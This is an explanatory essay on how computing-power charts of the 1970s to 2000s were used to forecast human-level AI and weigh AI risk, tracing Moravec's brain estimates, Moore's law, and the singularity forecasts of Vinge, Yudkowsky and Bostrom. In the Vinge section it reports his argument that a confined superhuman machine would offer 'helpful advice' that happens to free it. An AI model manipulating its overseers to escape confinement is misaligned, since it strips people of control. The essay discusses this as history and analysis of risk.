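# Computing-power charts of the 1980s and 1990s as early evidence about AI risk

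## What a chart of computing power shows and what it leaves out

A hardware chart plots computing speed, usually the speed that a fixed sum of money buys, against the year. From the 1970s to the 2000s, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and several others used such charts, or the trend behind them, to forecast when machines would match human intelligence. They usually estimated how fast a computer must run to do what a human brain does, marked that speed on the chart, and extended the trend to find the year it would reach that speed.

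The forecasts bear on AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI systems cause harm to a whole society or to the human species, up to extinction. If machines as capable as people were thirty or forty years away, so were any dangers that came with them, yet few people started preparing. Whether that was a mistake depends partly on what the charts measured, and people concluded more from them than those measurements supported.

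### Speed, work and price

The early charts gave speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one basic order to a processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist Nordhaus (2007) gives a simplified formula that divides the processor's clock rate, in ticks per second, by the number of ticks an instruction takes, and then by a million. A chip that runs at 100 million ticks a second and needs two ticks per instruction has a speed of 50 MIPS. By convention, the VAX 11-780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s, is rated at 1 MIPS, and Nordhaus estimates that it is about 150 million times as fast as a person calculating by hand. The unit is rough because some instructions take longer than others, so the same machine can get quite different ratings on different mixes of work.

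Charts of modern AI hardware count FLOP instead. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. FLOP per second measures speed, while total FLOP measures the amount of work done. A machine that performs a trillion FLOP per second does 86,400 trillion FLOP in a day. The computing needed to produce an AI model, called its training compute, is measured as a total, while the computing needed to run the finished model is measured as a speed, as were the brain estimates on the early charts.

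Price-performance is speed divided by cost. A $2,000 computer that does 10 MIPS offers 5 MIPS per $1,000. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) is a current example. It tracks graphics processors, the chips that run much of modern AI, in FLOP per second per dollar of purchase price, with prices converted to 2024 dollars. According to its notes, the chart uses each chip's theoretical peak speed and leaves out electricity, cooling, buildings and software. Our World in Data points out that better algorithms often bring large speedups on the same hardware. A chart of this kind can therefore overstate or understate what a dollar buys.

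### Why steady doubling makes a straight line

The doubling time is the number of years a quantity takes to double. Suppose $1,000 buys 1 MIPS today and the computing power it buys doubles every two years. After ten years, it has doubled five times, so $1,000 buys 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 MIPS. After twenty years, it has doubled ten times, and $1,000 buys 1,024 MIPS. In general, if the doubling time is T years, the starting amount is multiplied by 2^(t/T) after t years.

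On ordinary graph paper this growth is hard to read. If the twenty-year point sits at the top of a page 30 centimetres high, the ten-year point is less than a centimetre from the bottom, and nearly everything seems to happen at the end. A logarithmic scale solves the problem by giving equal heights to equal multiples, so that the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. If P is the amount of computing, then

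log P(t) = log P(0) + (t/T) × log 2

and this is the equation of a straight line whose slope depends only on T. The shorter the doubling time, the steeper the line. A line that bends upward means that the doubling time is itself shrinking, which is how Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, read a plot of MIPS per $1,000 since 1900. He put the doubling time at two years for the decades after the Second World War, 18 months for the 1980s and about 12 months for the late 1990s.

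The scale also means that a large error in the brain estimate changes the forecast date relatively little. If the estimate is too low by a factor of ten, computers need another 3.3 doublings to match the brain, which at two years each delays the date by less than seven years. A thousandfold error delays it by about twenty. A forecaster could therefore be very uncertain about the brain and still name a date within a lifetime, provided the trend held. This reasoning doesn't help if speed was the wrong thing to estimate.

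### Moore's law is about something else

People often call any of these lines "Moore's law", but Gordon Moore's own claim was narrower. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), written when Moore ran research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, is about how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each as cheap as possible. Putting more on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package, but past some point too many chips come out faulty and the cost per component rises again. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. This number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. The evidence was thin. According to the Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*, Moore had drawn the line through five points, covering 1959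 to 1964.

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, analyzed what had driven the trend. Since 1959 the number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore 1975) attributes a factor of about 20 to larger chips and a factor of about 32 to finer lines, which together make 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer design, chiefly from wasting less of the chip's surface. Moore thought designers could gain at most another factor of four that way, because the newest memory chips had almost no waste left to remove. He therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. The popular doubling time of 18 months appears in neither paper, though Nordhaus, among others, attributes it to the 1975 revision.

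Neither version of the law measures how fast a computer runs or what that speed costs. The trend in speed per dollar is older than the integrated circuit. Nordhaus assembled data on 253 computing devices going back to hand calculation and finds the break in the trend around 1944, when computers used relays and vacuum tubes. The cost of a computation fell at a logarithmic rate of 37 percent a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64 percent a year after that, which means it halved about every 22 months and then about every 13. Nordhaus calculates that computer performance grew 18 percent a year faster from 1982 to 2001 than Moore's law would indicate. That comparison seems to use the 18-month version, so the gap would be wider against the two-year doubling that Moore actually forecast.

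A slowdown in packing transistors onto chips may well slow the fall in the price of computing, but it need not stop it, so the end of Moore's law is not enough reason to dismiss the early forecasts. Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) took new chip types and cloud services into account and found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, with a slowdown only since the mid-2010s. For the chips used in AI, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the gain in performance per dollar at 49 percent a year since 2023, a doubling every 1.7 years. But performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, and Epoch AI attributes the later jump to buyers switching to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

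### Four steps from a chart to a warning

Getting from a line on logarithmic paper to the conclusion that AI might be dangerous takes four claims:

1. Computing gets cheaper.
2. AI projects use more of it.
3. More computing yields more capability, meaning that the systems can do more.
4. That capability is dangerous.

A chart of price-performance measures the first and nothing else. The evidence there was good even in the 1980s, and it has held up.

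Moravec estimated that general computer power grew a hundred-thousand-fold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, which he compared to the brain of an insect. Most AI programs got no more power as computing prices fell, because the budget for each machine shrank about as fast. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) describes researchers working on $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. Computer chess, which had corporate sponsors, was the most visible exception.

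Another question is whose computers should count. In an exchange about Moravec's forecast (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depends on the median researcher's machine or on the largest machine that any AI researcher can get. He pointed out that if it depends on the median machine, the field could speed up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing the rest.

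Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, far faster than chips have improved. Most of the difference comes from spending on training, which has risen about 3.5-fold a year. A forecast based only on price-performance would have overestimated the computing power used in AI during the 1970s and greatly underestimated it in the 2020s.

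The mark for the human brain stood in for evidence about what machines would be able to do. There is some reason for using it, since a brain is a physical object that thinks, and a computer of equal power might be able to do the same. But the mark does not show what a machine can do at a tenth or a hundredth of that speed, or whether anyone will know how to program a machine that reaches it. A relation fitted to data between the computing that AI systems use and how well they perform would settle more. The scaling laws of the past decade are the best-known examples. Moravec had something of this kind, a list of what robot vision programs could do at each level of power. They could follow a white line at 1 MIPS, track complicated patches of grey at 10, and stay on a road at 100. It is harder to say how much such a list is worth as evidence.

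The claim that capable machines would be dangerous is separate, and data on speed or skill cannot establish it. It requires an argument about what the machines would do, or what people would do with them. Moravec accepted the other three claims and drew a rather cheerful conclusion. He compared the advance of computers to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic already under water and social skill on the peaks, and proposed that people build arks and "adopt a seafaring life".

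### A comparison with the Keeling curve

The Keeling curve, a famous chart in climate science, has a similar limitation. It too measures an input, the carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Charles David Keeling's first reading there, on 29 March 1958, was 313 parts per million; UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026) reports the latest peak, from May of that year. The curve doesn't show temperatures, but a physical theory already connected them with the gas. In *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air* (1896), Arrhenius had worked out how much the ground would warm at given levels of the gas, for each band of latitude and each season. He calculated about 5 to 6 °C of warming for a doubling of the gas. He also noticed that each time the gas grows by the same multiple, the temperature rises by about the same number of degrees. With that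 rule, a reader could in principle turn Keeling's measurements into a forecast of warming.

The theory had spent most of those sixty years in disrepute. Researchers learned almost nothing of value about global warming for more than half a century after 1896, according to Physics Today's *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* (1997). The American Institute of Physics' *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026) explains that most experts dropped the idea after a laboratory measurement published in 1900 seemed to show that the carbon dioxide already in the air absorbed all the heat it could. Physicists and oceanographers fixed the theory only in the 1950s, just before Keeling started measuring. Monroe writes in *The History of the Keeling Curve* that the curve was getting serious attention by the early 1970s, more than a decade after the first readings. Arrhenius, who had calculated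 the warming himself, saw no threat in it because he expected a slightly warmer climate to be pleasant in Sweden.

The hardware charts combined well-documented figures for computing power with an estimate for the brain. Which of the four steps did they lack, and did that determine how people received them?

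## 1976 to 1988: Moravec compares computers with the brain

Moravec's forecasts grew out of his complaint that AI researchers' computers were too slow. In the mid-1970s he was a student at Stanford's AI laboratory, trying to make a computer steer a vehicle around obstacles using images from a television camera. The program needed several minutes to process each image. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) argued that the usual AI computer was about a million times too slow to match a human nervous system, that this explained much of the field's disappointing progress, and that falling prices could close the gap in ten years.

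### How slow was a PDP-10?

The computer was a PDP-10, the standard machine in AI research. It carried out about a million instructions a second and had cost about half a million dollars when new. Moravec compared it first with human vision, because physiologists understood the early layers of the visual system fairly well. Those layers apply simple operations, such as picking out edges, to a whole image at once. His estimate went like this:

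- The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so an image has about a million pixels.
- The visual cortex is about a thousand times as deep as the neurons that perform one simple operation, so it performs about a thousand operations on each image.
- The eye handles about ten images a second, which makes 10,000 operations a second, each on a million pixels.
- A carefully written PDP-10 program takes at least 160 seconds to do one such operation.

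Multiplying 10,000 by 160 gives a 1.6-million-fold shortfall. Moravec then lowered this figure because a program may not need to apply every operation to every part of every picture. He called the reduction an order of magnitude, though he divided by sixteen, and ended with an estimate of 100,000 PDP-10s for vision alone.

His second estimate covered the whole brain and used information theory. If a device can move from its present state to any of N equally likely next states, and the move takes t seconds, its "compute power" is

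log₂ N / t

in bits per second. In a millionth of a second a PDP-10 could execute one of 2⁵ instructions on one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That is 5 + 4 + 18 = 27 bits, or 27 million bits a second. Many sequences of instructions have the same outcome, so Moravec cut the figure to 8.5 million. For the brain he assumed 40 billion neurons, each of which either fires or doesn't in any given millisecond, and got 40 trillion bits a second. The ratio is nearly five million, which he rounded to "about a million".

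Moravec (1977), in *INTELLIGENT MACHINES*, an expanded version of the essay, presented the factor of a million as derived in two different ways. The agreement is weaker than it sounds, because each estimate includes at least one factor that is uncertain severalfold, and the second depends heavily on how one uses the computer. Moravec calculated that if engineers could rewire the PDP-10's circuits for every new task, its power would rise to about a trillion bits a second, only 40 times less than the brain's. A user who shared the machine and wrote in an interpreted language might get 10,000 bits a second, which is 4 billion times less than the brain's. At the rate of price decline that Moravec assumed, tenfold every five years, the difference between those two answers equals forty years of progress.

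Moravec was open about this, and warned of "some not unassailable assumptions". He was also sometimes careless. *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978) restates the vision estimate in hours and converts 10,000 operations a second to 3 million an hour, when the correct figure is 36 million. That makes the gap 1.2 million instead of the 100,000 he gives, unless he had taken the old allowance off again without saying so.

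### Two charts that were not yet one

Moravec needed prices to estimate when computers would match the brain. His 1976 essay includes a chart, drawn in text characters, that shows the price of a transistor falling from $100 in 1951 to a twentieth of a cent in 1976. Counting gains in speed and reliability, Moravec read this as a tenfold fall every five years. He expected a hundredfold fall over the next five years, because microprocessors were about to reach a mass market as transistor radios and pocket calculators had. He expected the fall to return to tenfold in the five years after that.

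A small computer called the LSI-11, with extra memory, then cost about $1,000 and was somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. A million of them, roughly the equivalent of a human brain by Moravec's estimate, would cost $1 billion. If the hoped-for boom in microprocessors cut prices a thousandfold, human equivalence would cost $1 million in 1986. At the usual rate of improvement, it would reach that price in 1991.

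Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, added a second chart that, unlike the price chart, includes brains. It plots machines and animals together by computing power and memory. A pocket calculator is at the bottom, a bee is near the Cray supercomputer, and a human is close to the top, just below a sperm whale. This chart has no dates. The hardware charts that became famous show both dates and comparisons with brains.

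### Octopuses and aeroplanes

Moravec also had to explain why anyone would succeed in programming a mind once computers were fast enough. He gave one argument from evolution and one from engineering.

Moravec's evolutionary argument is that intelligence has evolved more than once. Our last common ancestor with the octopus was something like a hydra, with a simple net of nerves and no brain. Yet an octopus in a Jacques Cousteau film works out how to pull the cork from a fishbowl and eat the lobster inside. Birds separated from our line about 300 million years ago, and they handle difficult learning tasks with parts of the forebrain that mammals don't have. Moravec thought that if unguided evolution produced intelligence several times, intelligence can't be all that hard to build.

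This argument has some merit. A single case of evolved intelligence would tell us little, because any species that asks how easily intelligence evolves must come from a lineage where it did. Separate cases don't have that problem. But the intelligence that evolved repeatedly was the kind found in crows and octopuses, and only one lineage has built computers. Moravec avoided this objection partly by suggesting that humans might not be the most intelligent animals.

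In his engineering argument, Moravec compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but people who tried it with weak engines struggled. "With enough power anything will fly", he wrote, even a shingle. Engineers refined their wings once they had some bad aeroplanes to experiment with. In the same way, he expected AI researchers with fast computers to start with clumsy programs, compare them, and use the better ones to help design the next. The comparison makes a good case for faster computers but is less useful for predicting when AI will arrive. An aircraft designer can calculate how much power a given wing needs, whereas Moravec had to infer the computing power needed for thinking from the size of the brain.

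The essay closes with a section called "Bombast", where Moravec accuses colleagues of hiding the hardware shortage. He thought they feared that admitting it would make AI look impractical and cost them their funding, and that they looked down on engineering because they wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics.

### McCarthy's objections

One of the people he had in mind was surely his adviser, John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is a page of notes that McCarthy wrote that same month, and he begins it by doubting the essay's conclusions in general. He saw no guarantee that the ideas then current in AI would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that, with good enough programs,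 existing computers could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision.

Moravec had written that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems" and that only slow machines made them impractical. McCarthy called this "simply false" and argued from Moravec's own numbers. By those numbers, seeing takes a thousand simple operations per image and a PDP-10 needs 160 seconds for each, so it could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The newer KL-10 would need less than nine hours, so if a brute-force solution to vision existed, Moravec could demonstrate it in an overnight run.

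It is a good objection, because a slow computer can run any program a fast one can if it has enough memory.

A slow computer prevents a researcher from trying things out. In the 1978 version, Moravec wrote that he often had to process tens of images before he could tell whether a change to his program had helped. This took hours, and many promising ideas would have stretched it to days or weeks. That is a strong case for faster machines, but only because they speed up research. It gives no reason to expect success at the moment when a computer matches the brain's computing power.

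McCarthy shared the "general optimism" and conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase in processing power". In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled a starker disagreement, in which McCarthy held that existing computers were sufficient and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. In *Ripples and Puddles*, another later essay, Moravec granted that this view can seem plausible for reasoning but called it "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

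### A threat that Moravec welcomed

In his 1976 essay, Moravec called for better computers and didn't mention danger. Two years later, in *The Endless Frontier*, he wrote that "intelligent machines, however benevolent, threaten our existence" because they would compete with us for the same ecological niche. He predicted that "we will simply be outclassed" by machines that would cost less to make and maintain than people, could work in space without life support, and would redesign themselves.

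Moravec asked why any sane person wouldn't try to delay this for as long as possible. He answered that if the United States stopped developing technology, it would lose to the Soviet military or to its trading partners, and if all of humanity stopped, a virus or an asteroid would eventually wipe it out. He added that the machines would carry on human culture, and that people might keep up by having a robot surgeon replace their brains, one clump of neurons at a time, with a computer simulation.

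The early forecasts included an explicit statement that AI might displace the human species, along with advice to go ahead with developing it. Moravec inferred this threat from economics and evolution, and used the chart only to estimate when it would arrive.

### The retina in *Mind Children*

By the mid-1980s Moravec had stopped expecting an Apollo programme for AI, or even a supercomputer, and decided to present the case "more rigorously and more dispassionately" in a book. *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988) replaced the earlier brain estimates with one that started from the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina is well understood to detect edges and motion. Robot vision programs do the same job, and the instructions they need can be counted.

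Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimates that a program takes about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point in an image. The retina does this at about a million points, ten times a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions a second (100 × 1,000,000 × 10). In 1988 Moravec multiplied the retina figure by 10,000 to estimate 10 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, equates the retina with one Cray 2, then among the fastest computers in the world, and the brain with ten thousand of them.

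The retina comparison improves on the 1976 estimate because it compares a piece of the nervous system with a program that does the same work, so nobody has to decide how many bits a firing neuron is worth. The factor of 10,000 used to scale up from the retina to the whole brain is less reliable. Moravec recalls that he scaled by the number of neurons, but his 1978 figures, 20 million neurons in the retina and 40 billion in the brain, give a factor of only 2,000. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and the estimate rose to 100 trillion. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) calls the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation". That seems right, because the retina repeats one small circuit, and the rest of the brain may use its cells more or less efficiently.

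The nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle made a similar calculation in *Brain limits* and reported good agreement with Moravec. Merkle estimated that the retina performs 10 billion additions a second, ten times Moravec's figure, and that the brain does 100 to 10,000 times as much computation as the retina. That gives the brain one trillion to 100 trillion operations a second, a range wide enough to include both of Moravec's estimates.

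To get a date, Moravec extended the curve of computing cost, assuming a thousandfold improvement every twenty years. McCarthy refereed the manuscript for Harvard University Press at the end of 1986. His *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986) recommends publication and describes the extrapolations of computer power as "rather dull, though not inaccurate". In the covering letter, he added that the extrapolations were already well known and that the later chapters were more interesting. He also wanted Moravec to be franker about his wishful thinking. The physicist Roger Penrose, who reviewed the published book for The New York Review of Books, objected to the assumption that a powerful enough computer could do whatever a brain does.

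### How the estimates moved

In 2004 Moravec described how his expectations had changed over thirty years, but his recollections don't always match what he published at the time. The last column of the table draws on the essays and books already mentioned, Moravec's 1998 paper about when hardware would match the brain, and a magazine article, *Rise of the Robots*.

| Period | Brain estimate, operations per second | Price and date as recalled in 2004 | Price and date in the texts of the time |
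|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 to 1976 | 1 trillion | A few billion dollars, about 1984 | $1 million, 1986 |
| Late 1970s | About 1 trillion (a million PDP-10s) | A supercomputer, about 2000 | A medium-large computer's price, about 1988; or $10 million by 2000 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | $10,000, 2020 or 2030 | $10 million before 2010; $1,000 by 2030 |
| 1998 to 2000 | 100 trillion | $1,000, about 2030 | Cheap machines in the 2020s; robots that rival people by 2050 |

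The biggest mismatch is in the first row. Moravec remembers proposing an effort on the scale of the Moon landings, but the 1976 essay put the price of the same computing power at $1 million, which was far too optimistic. He reports that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers to get 10 trillion operations a second for about $6 million, a record low price. This is a little better than the trillion per million dollars that Moravec had predicted in the essay for 1986.

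Between the 1976 and 1998 forecasts in the table, Moravec's date for human equivalence moved back by roughly 35 to 45 years, mostly because the forecasts are for different machines. His estimate of the brain's computing power grew a hundredfold, which adds about 13 years if computing power per dollar doubles every two years. The price he had in mind for the computer fell from $1 million to $1,000, which adds another 20. Together these changes account for 33 years of the delay, most of it from the lower price.

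### Did the book predict AI by 2010?

People still disagree about what *Mind Children* predicted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for more than two decades, reads it as predicting human-level AI around 2010 and cites it as an early example of a method he says never works. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and several others reply that the book makes no such prediction.

The disputed passage is a conditional forecast about hardware. Moravec wrote that if "this rate of improvement were to continue into the next century", a supercomputer costing $10 million would reach 10 trillion operations a second before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 would do so by 2030. The two dates are consistent. A ten-thousandfold fall in price takes about 27 years at his rate, so a $1,000 machine in 2030 implies a $10 million one in about 2003.

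A prediction of AI in 2010 also assumes that human-level AI arrives as soon as the largest computer matches the brain. Yudkowsky thinks that Moravec's reasoning commits him to this assumption, but the book gives later dates for the machines themselves. One heading reads "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028, and a later passage describes "the robot who will work alongside us in half a century", with perception and movement about as good as ours and far better reasoning. The publisher's description also promised human equivalence within forty years, changed to fifty on the 1990 paperback. Three years after the book came out, Moravec predicted that robots with most human abilities would arrive between 2030 and 2040. Two interviewers, Blair in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* and Platt in *Superhumanism*, give 2040 as his date.

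Yudkowsky's reading has some support. Moravec did predict "truly smart machines by 2010", but he did so in 1978, based on a loose analogy between the pace of technology and the pace of evolution. It is also fair to ask why, if computing power was the main thing missing, someone wouldn't spend $10 million on a human-level machine as soon as it was possible, rather than wait twenty years. Moravec answered in the 1998 paper that nobody would tie up such a rare and expensive computer to develop one artificial human when real ones were plentiful. He was wrong about what people would pay, since AI companies now spend far more than that to train a single model, but his belief explains why his dates for AI follow the price of ordinary computers.

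Training is another reason not to expect AI as soon as computers match the brain's computing power. A neural network has to run an enormous number of times while it learns, so a computer that can only just run one in real time would take many years to train it. Moravec's brain estimates cover only the computation needed to run a finished mind.

Judging by the book, Moravec expected the largest computers to match the brain's computing power before 2010 and desktop computers to do so by 2030. He seems to have expected machines that matched people to arrive between the late 2020s and about 2040.

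## 1993 to 2005: Vinge and Kurzweil turn the trend into a forecast of the singularity

Moravec used the falling price of computing to estimate when machines would match people. Vernor Vinge wanted to know what would happen after that. In March 1993 he told a NASA symposium that machines more intelligent than people would design still better machines, faster each time, until people could neither foresee nor control events. He called this the singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that in mathematics a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because it grows towards infinity.

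The statistician I. J. Good had described such a runaway in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build a machine before 2000 that would set it off. Vinge predicted a later date, which he based on the hardware trend.

### Vinge's thirty years

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He described four ways this might happen: people might build an intelligent computer, a large network might "wake up", people might become so closely tied to their computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend heavily on better hardware, and Vinge based his date "largely" on hardware's steady improvement. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts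 had been making this kind of claim for thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge cited *Mind Children* for the trend but drew no chart and showed no calculation. His window for the arrival of minds better than ours is close to Moravec's dates for hardware that matches the brain, although Moravec's dates were only for computing power.

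Vinge recognized that hardware as powerful as the brain might come before the software for human-level intelligence. He thought it probably foolish to expect such intelligence before computers matched the brain's power, and he expected the software to take "lots of false starts and experimentation". In that case, human-level machines would arrive only when hardware was well past the brain's power. He didn't estimate how long that work would take, or explain why 2030 left enough time for it.

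The brain estimate was even less certain. In August 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks". The participants broadly agreed that machines could think, but their estimates of the hardware shortfall differed by a factor of ten million. By Vinge's account, most accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which might leave the computers of 1992 short by a factor of ten billion.

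Vinge thought the singularity might never come if the pessimists were right. Chip designers needed more and more automation to cope with the complexity of their work, and without it, hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s.

 

By that reasoning, the hardware trend depends on progress in AI, so if the brain is harder to match, the crossing might never happen rather than just come later. The reasoning also gave readers something to check within about ten years.

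### What Vinge feared

Vinge thought the world after the singularity could be "pretty bad". He considered human extinction possible, and perhaps not the most frightening outcome, given the various ways people treat animals. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines and using only their results. Vinge replied that if you were locked in your house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, then over years of your own time you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He also distrusted built-in rules, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and competition would favour the more dangerous models.

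These arguments support the last of the four steps, from capable machines to dangerous ones. They rely on the hardware trend only for the idea that machines will think much faster than people.

Vinge meant the paper as a warning, but he also imagined immortality and minds that merge. He admitted that he would sometimes feel more comfortable if all this were a thousand years away instead of twenty. Yet he called for little action. He wrote that progress would continue even if every government were "in deadly fear" of it, because a country that banned the work would only ensure that someone else got there first. He thought people could at best influence the starting conditions. He had hoped that enhancing human intelligence would be a safer route, but ended up unsure. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* still made the forecast conditional on computing improving exponentially "for another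 few decades".

### Yudkowsky's infinite series

Vinge expected each generation of machines to arrive sooner than the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this into arithmetic. In a message to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, Yudkowsky (1996) started from the rule that computing power doubles every two years, and took this to mean two years of researchers' work. If the researchers are programs running on the computers they improve, they finish the next two years' work in one year, the next in six months, and so on:

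2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Computing power therefore becomes infinite four years after the programs reach human level. Two days later Yudkowsky announced *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay based on the same idea. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes its opening lines, which combine current computing speeds, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's computing power to reach a date of 2021. That date may come from a revision, since *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* dates from 2001. The passage reminded Papworth of a joke that Elvis impersonators were multiplying so fast that they would make up a third of the world's population by 2019.

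The economist Robin Hanson had already raised a better objection. Getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter minds take longer over each improvement. Yudkowsky answered that "recursive Moore's Law" would outrun any task, however its difficulty grew. His own series shows that this is wrong. Suppose each doubling takes d times as much work as the one before. The computers are also twice as fast each time, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of d/2, and the total is

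2 + 2(d/2) + 2(d/2)² + … = 4/(2 − d) years, provided d is less than 2.

With d = 1, this gives Yudkowsky's four years, and with d = 1.5 it gives eight. At d = 2 every doubling takes two years, which is the ordinary trend, and above 2 progress slows down. Yudkowsky had assumed that d = 1, which Hanson doubted. There was some evidence for a higher value. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, noted that a new chip took about 400 engineers, that a modern chip factory could cost over $2 billion, and that both figures had grown over the years. Another subscriber, Leitl (1996), rejected the two-year doubling itself, because memory bandwidth was hardly rising.

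Yudkowsky meant all this as a promise. When he announced the essay, he offered an interim meaning of life, "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Two weeks later he assured the list that the superhuman minds "will be ethical and they won't knock us off". He reasoned that a mind able to question all its goals would look for whatever objective purpose life has and act on it. If human lives turned out to have no objective meaning, he didn't care whether the machines ground people up for spare atoms. He later declared everything he had written up to 2002 obsolete and became one of the best-known people warning about AI. The doubling times were not evidence for either attitude over the other.

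### Bostrom separates hardware from software

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same trend more carefully. He took Moravec's 100 trillion (10¹⁴) operations per second as a lower estimate for the brain. For an upper estimate, he assumed a computer would have to simulate every neuron. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

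The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations per second, about six doublings short of the lower estimate and sixteen short of the upper one. With a doubling time of 12 or 18 months, Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024, though AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for access to such machines. He treated Moore's law as a law about processor speed and trusted it to hold for only about fifteen more years. The dates for the upper estimate fall after that, so they depend on technologies he listed as then in development, such as stacked chips and finer circuits made with X-rays.

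For the software, Bostrom proposed a neural network that would learn like a child, using cameras, microphones and robot limbs. He gave evidence that the brain doesn't rely on a huge amount of inborn wiring, which neuroscientists would have to decipher before this approach could work. When experimenters rerouted visual signals to the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, that region became sensitive to visual features. In people who went blind early in life, the visual cortex can help them read Braille. Much of the cortex therefore seems to be general-purpose tissue that specializes through learning. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough about the cortex's principles by 2012.

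This account explains better than Moravec's or Vinge's how computing power might become ability, because with a general learning method, programmers don't have to write each skill by hand. It leaves open how much ability a given amount of computing power would produce. Bostrom also thought that backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons, but AI companies now use it to train their largest models.

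In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 260 trillion operations per second, so hardware had passed the lower estimate on schedule. He also reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had only meant to outline the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he put the probability below 50 percent.

Bostrom used the trend mainly to estimate when superintelligence might arrive. He expected it to bring better medicines and less drudgery, but he also gave about a paragraph to a clear warning that it might threaten the survival of the human species. He wrote that whether programmers could guarantee it would be harmless was "a contentious topic", and he thought people would probably build it without a guarantee.

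### Kurzweil's 49 machines

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the chart famous. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers, starting with the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census. The points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale. He put the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by 2001. Moravec had noticed the same upward curve, but Kurzweil treated it as a law that would hold for another century.

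Kurzweil argued that each computing technology improves slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all, and that a new one takes over as the old one slows. Integrated circuits were the fifth such technology. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next. The four earlier transitions are decent evidence that the trend can outlast any one technology, but weaker evidence that the next transition will come on time.

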